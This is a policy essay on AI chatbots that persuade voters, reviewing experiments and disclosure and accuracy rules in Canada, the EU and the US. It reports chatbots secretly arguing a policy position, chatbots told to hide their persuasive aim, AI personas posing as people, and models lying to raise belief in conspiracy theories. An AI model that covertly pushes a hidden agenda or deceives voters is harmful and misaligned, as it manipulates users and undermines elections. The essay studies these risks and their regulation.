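The best-known study of campaign chatbots appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles to chat with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their country's election.

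In a Canadian study, a single conversation of six to ten minutes with a chatbot changed some voters' stated choice. Lin, who worked on the study, reports in *Governing AI Persuasion* that 1 in 11 voters switched to Mark Carney after talking to a chatbot that supported him, and 1 in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre after talking to one that supported Poilievre. Lin describes this as a shift of about 10 percentage points, though the fractions work out to about 9% and 8%. He puts the usual effect of television and digital advertising at 0.5 to 2 points.

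The Polish effects were similar in size to the Canadian ones, but the American effects were much smaller. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Roughly 30% of the immediate effect in the United States lasted more than a month. The Canadian figure of 1 in 13 is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot would do in a presidential race where most people have already decided how to vote. It is also based on what people told researchers, not how they voted, and effects may be smaller outside an experiment.

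The chatbots persuaded mainly with facts and evidence rather than emotional appeals or personal tailoring, so much of their influence counts as persuasion, which the AI Act permits. But some of their factual claims were wrong, and Lin adds that training a model to be more persuasive tends to make it less accurate.

**The Canadian proposals.** Lin's policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, starts from a gap in the Canada Elections Act. Online content counts as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a "placement cost", meaning a charge for space or for access to an audience. A chatbot on a party's own website has no such cost, so it doesn't need the statement of authorisation that advertisements carry. The party must still report what it spent on the chatbot during an election.

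The first three proposals are for Elections Canada, which could act through guidance. The last two need Parliament.

1. Treat chatbots that promote or oppose a party or candidate as regulated campaign activity.
2. Count payments for distributing a chatbot, such as a fee to put it on a news site, as a placement cost.
3. List the costs of chatbots separately in campaign accounts.
4. Require a constant notice during campaign periods that the user is talking to an AI and who sponsors it. Sponsors would also keep a record of the chatbot's instructions and of the claims it may not make.
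5. Extend the notice to the whole year, because persuasion between elections can last.

None of these proposals limits how persuasive a chatbot may be, which makes them easier to defend in court but means they may not reduce the persuasion that motivated them. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels did not significantly lower the persuading chatbot's success. Disclosure may work differently in politics, where people often distrust the other side. The stronger argument for the Canadian plan is that investigators would learn who paid for a chatbot and what the sponsor instructed it to do.

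### What US law covered at the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used chatbots on a large scale before the November 2026 elections, mostly by text message. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over when the voter replies. One company, Vector Political, said in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. About 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

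Federal law barely covered these conversations. In February 2024, after fake calls in President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent to use them. The ruling does not cover AI-generated text.

The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in 2024. It only clarified that existing bans on misrepresentation apply whatever the technology, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. Those bans bind candidates and their agents, but not political action committees or foreign governments. A campaign chatbot that speaks honestly for its own candidate does not break them.

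State law covered more, though unevenly. More than two dozen states had passed laws on political deepfakes by 2025, but these mainly concern fake images, audio and video. Disclosure laws apply more directly to chatbots that text voters. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, NPR reports, and New Jersey was considering a similar requirement. Most other states give voters no comparable right to know that they are talking to a machine.

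California's better-known chatbot law, SB 243, instead regulates companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), the law focuses on telling users they are talking to an AI and on safety measures such as directing people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The think tank counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in early 2026. The main themes it found included child protection, mental health services and data, but not elections.

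None of these laws was aimed at general chatbots that voters ask for advice. The day before the midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

### Chatbots that pose as people

On paper, the strictest rules apply to "Marie", the chatbot in the neighbourhood forum. In the EU, it conflicts with the AI Act's duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI, and Article 5 may apply if it deceives them. If the campaign intends it to win votes, it will also count as high-risk once the Act's high-risk rules apply. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that large platforms act against fake accounts and bot networks.

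These rules work only if an authority can find and punish the operator, which is realistic for a local party but much less so for a foreign state. The Regulatory Review describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, about AI personas that build psychological profiles of their targets and adapt their messages as they go. One file covered 117 members of the US Congress. The US Justice Department has pursued foreign operations under laws on sanctions, money laundering and foreign agents, but only case by case.

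### The free-speech objection

Stricter rules in the United States would have to survive challenges under the First Amendment, which broadly protects anonymous political speech. The Regulatory Review notes that courts have been sceptical of disclosure duties that discourage people from speaking. The Future of Privacy Forum has a related concern about bills that require repeated notices during a conversation, because they force a company to say something. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds.

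One reply to the free-speech objection is to regulate the methods of manipulation and leave the content alone. The Regulatory Review cites proposals to make platforms more transparent, label AI accounts, and warn voters in advance about common falsehoods. This answers only part of the objection, because a mandatory label is still compelled speech. But a campaign that has to tell voters "you are talking to an AI" can still argue whatever it likes. The Supreme Court also upheld sponsor disclaimers on election advertisements in *Citizens United* (2010), a decision that otherwise loosened campaign regulation.

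The objection is much stronger against a ban like Brazil's on voting advice, or a cap on how persuasive a chatbot may be. Either would restrict accurate political argument along with false claims. But even modest disclosure laws face political resistance. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review counts the bot disclosure laws among the task force's targets.

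## Does the evidence justify special rules for conversation

Special rules for chatbots restrict speech and create work for companies, so a regulator needs a reason to treat a conversation more strictly than a leaflet with the same message. One possible reason is the interactivity premium, the extra persuasive effect of a conversation over static text. To justify special rules, the premium would have to be real and matter outside experiments, and a rule aimed at conversation would have to work better than one aimed at deception or hidden intent.

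### How much conversation adds

The strongest evidence that conversation persuades more than static text comes from the United Kingdom. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants in total, in which AI models argued for a position on a political issue. Some participants read a 200-word AI message instead of chatting. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points more than GPT-4o's static message did, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%.

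If conversation's extra 2.94 points equal 41% of the static message's effect, the message alone had an effect of 2.94 ÷ 0.41, or about 7.2 points. For GPT-4.5, the figure was 3.60 ÷ 0.52, or about 6.9 points. The messages therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of the conversations, as long as people read them.

The conversations were interactive, but they also lasted nine minutes on average and had room for many more facts than the messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the models' persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, ten extra claims would account for the conversations' entire advantage. This is only a correlation, but it means that conversations may persuade more because they give people more information, rather than because they are interactive.

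An American experiment kept the facts and claims the same in every format. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), participants moved about 2.5 to 4 points towards the opposing view. Conversation was not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant difference between eight one-shot and four interactive conditions, although its table of studies lists seven and five. This is weaker evidence against a persuasive advantage for conversation than it seems, because the meta-analysis pooled differences between AI and human persuaders. If the humans could converse too, an advantage that helped both equally would cancel out. A second analysis, which also accounted for the AI model and the topic,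 favoured conversation. But it had only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have picked up chance patterns.

*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared a chatbot with a single AI message among 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened. The chatbot raised their intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points on a 100-point scale, the message by 12.9, and material by medical experts by 7.5. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the message.

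The difference between the two AI formats was not significant, but Sehgal and colleagues caution that this does not mean they are equally effective. For the stool test, the plausible range ran from 3.1 points in favour of the message to 4.8 in favour of the chatbot, so the chatbot could have an advantage as large as the British one. For colonoscopy, the range reached only 1.9 points in the chatbot's favour, so an advantage of that size is unlikely.

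The newest direct test is *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), in which 903 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief then fell by 14.6 points among those who discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, by 11.8 among those who received a single message tailored to their reasons, and by 1.4 among those who chatted about something else. The message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect. The difference between the dialogue and the message was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.6 points or more.

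| What the AI tried to change | Conversation | Single message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinion (GPT-4o) | 10.1 points | 7.2 points | 2.9, significant |
| Political opinion (GPT-4.5) | 10.5 points | 6.9 points | 3.6, significant |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 14.6 points | 11.8 points | 2.8, not significant |
| Intention to take a stool test | 13.8 points | 12.9 points | 0.9, not significant |

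The conspiracy figures are before-and-after changes, while the others are comparisons with a control group. Even so, conversation added about three points in both the British and conspiracy experiments. The results differ in statistical significance mainly because the British study was much larger. Conversation probably does make political arguments more persuasive, but most of the persuasive effect does not depend on it.

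### Does it matter outside experiments?

People in these experiments had agreed to take part and give the AI their attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot pushes a view during ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
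- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

One overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), about ten times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the stealth persuasion by 1.

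Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. His experiment covers only one policy, and it does not compare conversation with static text, so it provides no evidence on whether conversation is more persuasive. A small effect could still matter if a widely used chatbot had a hidden agenda. Among ten million users, a one-percentage-point shift would be 100,000 people.

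The hidden persuasion, which is closer to manipulation, had much less effect than the open kind. This is awkward for regulators, because a rule aimed at the largest effects would restrict open argument, which the AI Act permits.

AI is very persuasive once people engage with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its influence extended beyond survey answers.

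*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the main limit on AI persuasion is getting people's attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. By that estimate, AI would save campaigns money, but they would still have to pay to reach voters.

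Reply rates to campaign chatbots support him. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one midterm campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters answered the chatbot's texts. If that campaign had texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would have replied. Even if an overt conversation had the same effect on them as on Kalla's participants, only about 360 would have changed their answer. At the 5% to 10% reply rates NPR reported, the number would be 1,050 to 2,100. That could decide a close local race, but votes for a candidate are probably harder to change than views on one economic policy.

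Tadepalli also argues that the midterm results show no sign of AI persuasion. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and most of that money went to advertisements rather than conversations.

The attention argument is also less convincing for general chatbots. A voter who asks ChatGPT which party to support has already given it her attention. Kalla's stealth result is the closest evidence on such chatbots. It is reassuring, but his chatbot waited for a topic to come up and did not answer requests for voting advice.

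### What happens when people learn the chatbot's purpose

In the week before the AI Act's Article 50 duty to inform took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether an AI label makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

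The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the notices differed:

| What participants saw | Change in opinion on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, but disclosing the intent cut the effect roughly in half. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more in their minds, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

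The label probably failed because almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, with or without a label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to one. A label might matter more for a chatbot that people mistake for a person, such as "Marie" in the neighbourhood forum. But Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind* reports little sign that persuasion depended on people knowing the source was an AI.

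A duty that requires only the label therefore gives people little protection against persuasion. It may still be worth having, because people are entitled to know what they are talking to and may decide not to continue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not properly test whether people would stop, because participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation.

Disclosing the intent to persuade looks much better, but the evidence is mixed. When Costello and colleagues warned people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, belief dropped by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, which was not a detectable difference. After their shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues also concluded that labels modelled on current e-commerce standards appear insufficient.

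One possible explanation is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed much more. Their notice quoted the instruction to hide the goal, which would make most people suspicious. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would leave that line out, and its notice might then have less effect. The researchers acknowledge that they tested all the parts together and cannot tell which one worked. They also chose issues on which people had been easy to persuade before, and they expect the effect could fade as people get used to such notices.

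### Accuracy rules and warnings to users

An accuracy rule would limit what a chatbot may claim rather than require it to disclose its purpose. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued either for or against it. When it was free to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it.

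Instructing the AI to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Corrections after the conversation could also undo the harm, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. This suggests that developers can prevent much of the harm without making chatbots less useful for correcting false beliefs.

When Costello and colleagues told an AI to argue against conspiracy theories without facts or reasoning, its effect fell from 10.9 points to 3.8. If facts account for most of the persuasion, accuracy matters because a chatbot that cannot invent facts loses much of its power to mislead. In political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

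But an accuracy rule works best where the truth is fairly clear. It would stop the mayoral candidate's chatbot from inventing a plan to close the hospital, but not from listing ten true arguments for the candidate and omitting every argument against. A regulator could hardly demand balance from a campaign. Disclosure of intent is more useful in that case because it gives the voter a reason to look for the other side.

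People can also learn to be more careful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. In one experiment, another group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. The study concludes that this kind of intervention offers some protection.

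Unlike disclosure, warnings don't depend on the operator being honest. A foreign government running a chatbot like "Marie" will not publish the chatbot's instructions, but a school or an electoral authority can still warn voters. However, people remember a warning given just before a conversation much more easily than a lesson from last year. General suspicion of chatbots could also lead people to ignore accurate information from them.

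### Would a rule aimed at conversation work better?

The debating experiments came closest to testing a limit on conversation itself. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI write at human speed, in messages of about 50 words, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The conversations had about as many turns as before, so the amount of information seems to matter more than the exchange itself.

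A legal cap on speed and length could therefore reduce persuasion, but it would also make honest chatbots less useful. A mild cap might achieve nothing. When Costello and colleagues asked an AI to be brief, it wrote about half as many words, and they found no difference in how persuasive it was, though they could have detected only a large one.

A rule that covered only conversation would also be easy to avoid. A campaign could replace its chatbot with one tailored AI message per voter and, if the conspiracy results carry over to politics, keep about 79% of the effect. A rule on false claims or hidden intent could cover both chatbots and single messages.

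Another gap in the duties on model makers is that small models can be made as persuasive as much larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a much larger GPT-4o model. They estimate that training Llama took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The Code of Practice's manipulation duties would therefore probably not cover it, so a rule on persuasive chatbots needs to apply to the organisation that runs them.

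**The case for specific rules now**

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that regulators must address the intent behind a persuasive system. They want disclosure of that intent to be binding and open to outside audit, because a campaign could otherwise lie about its chatbot. They see the EU's political advertising regulation as a promising model. Lin makes similar proposals for sponsor notices and record-keeping in Canada.

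The best argument for special rules for conversation is that chatbot conversations are hard to scrutinize. Journalists and rival campaigns can read a leaflet and challenge it, but they cannot see thousands of private conversations, each of them different. An authority that can inspect the chatbot's instructions restores some of that scrutiny, which would be worth having even if conversation were no more persuasive than text.

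Kalla, Simon and Tadepalli provide the main reasons to wait before adopting special rules, although their arguments concern the size of the danger, not which laws to pass. Experiments have found large effects, but clear effects have not yet appeared in elections, and people's attention remains scarce. General rules against deception and unfair commercial practices already apply to chatbots. A regulator who waits could learn from the first cases under the AI Act and avoid a rule that burdens useful chatbots for little benefit.

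Waiting is also risky, because models are improving quickly and a regulator may notice a distorted election only afterwards. This risk is a good reason to require records and disclosure now, since both impose a fairly small burden and would produce the missing evidence, but it is a much weaker reason to limit persuasive conversation itself.

Other researchers in this debate have not taken a side on the law. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the premium without arguing that conversation needs its own rules, and Sehgal and colleagues focused on cancer screening. Hölbling and colleagues ask regulators to consider transparency of intent and the design of interactions but do not propose a particular law. David Rand, who worked on several of the experiments, told AIhub that the challenge is to limit the harm and help people resist AI persuasion, but he did not name a law.

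A better test of whether conversation needs special rules would give real voters the same facts through either a chatbot or a written message, and tell half of each group about the sponsor's intent. If the chatbot were still clearly more persuasive, and disclosure reduced that advantage, the case for treating chatbots differently from leaflets would be much stronger.
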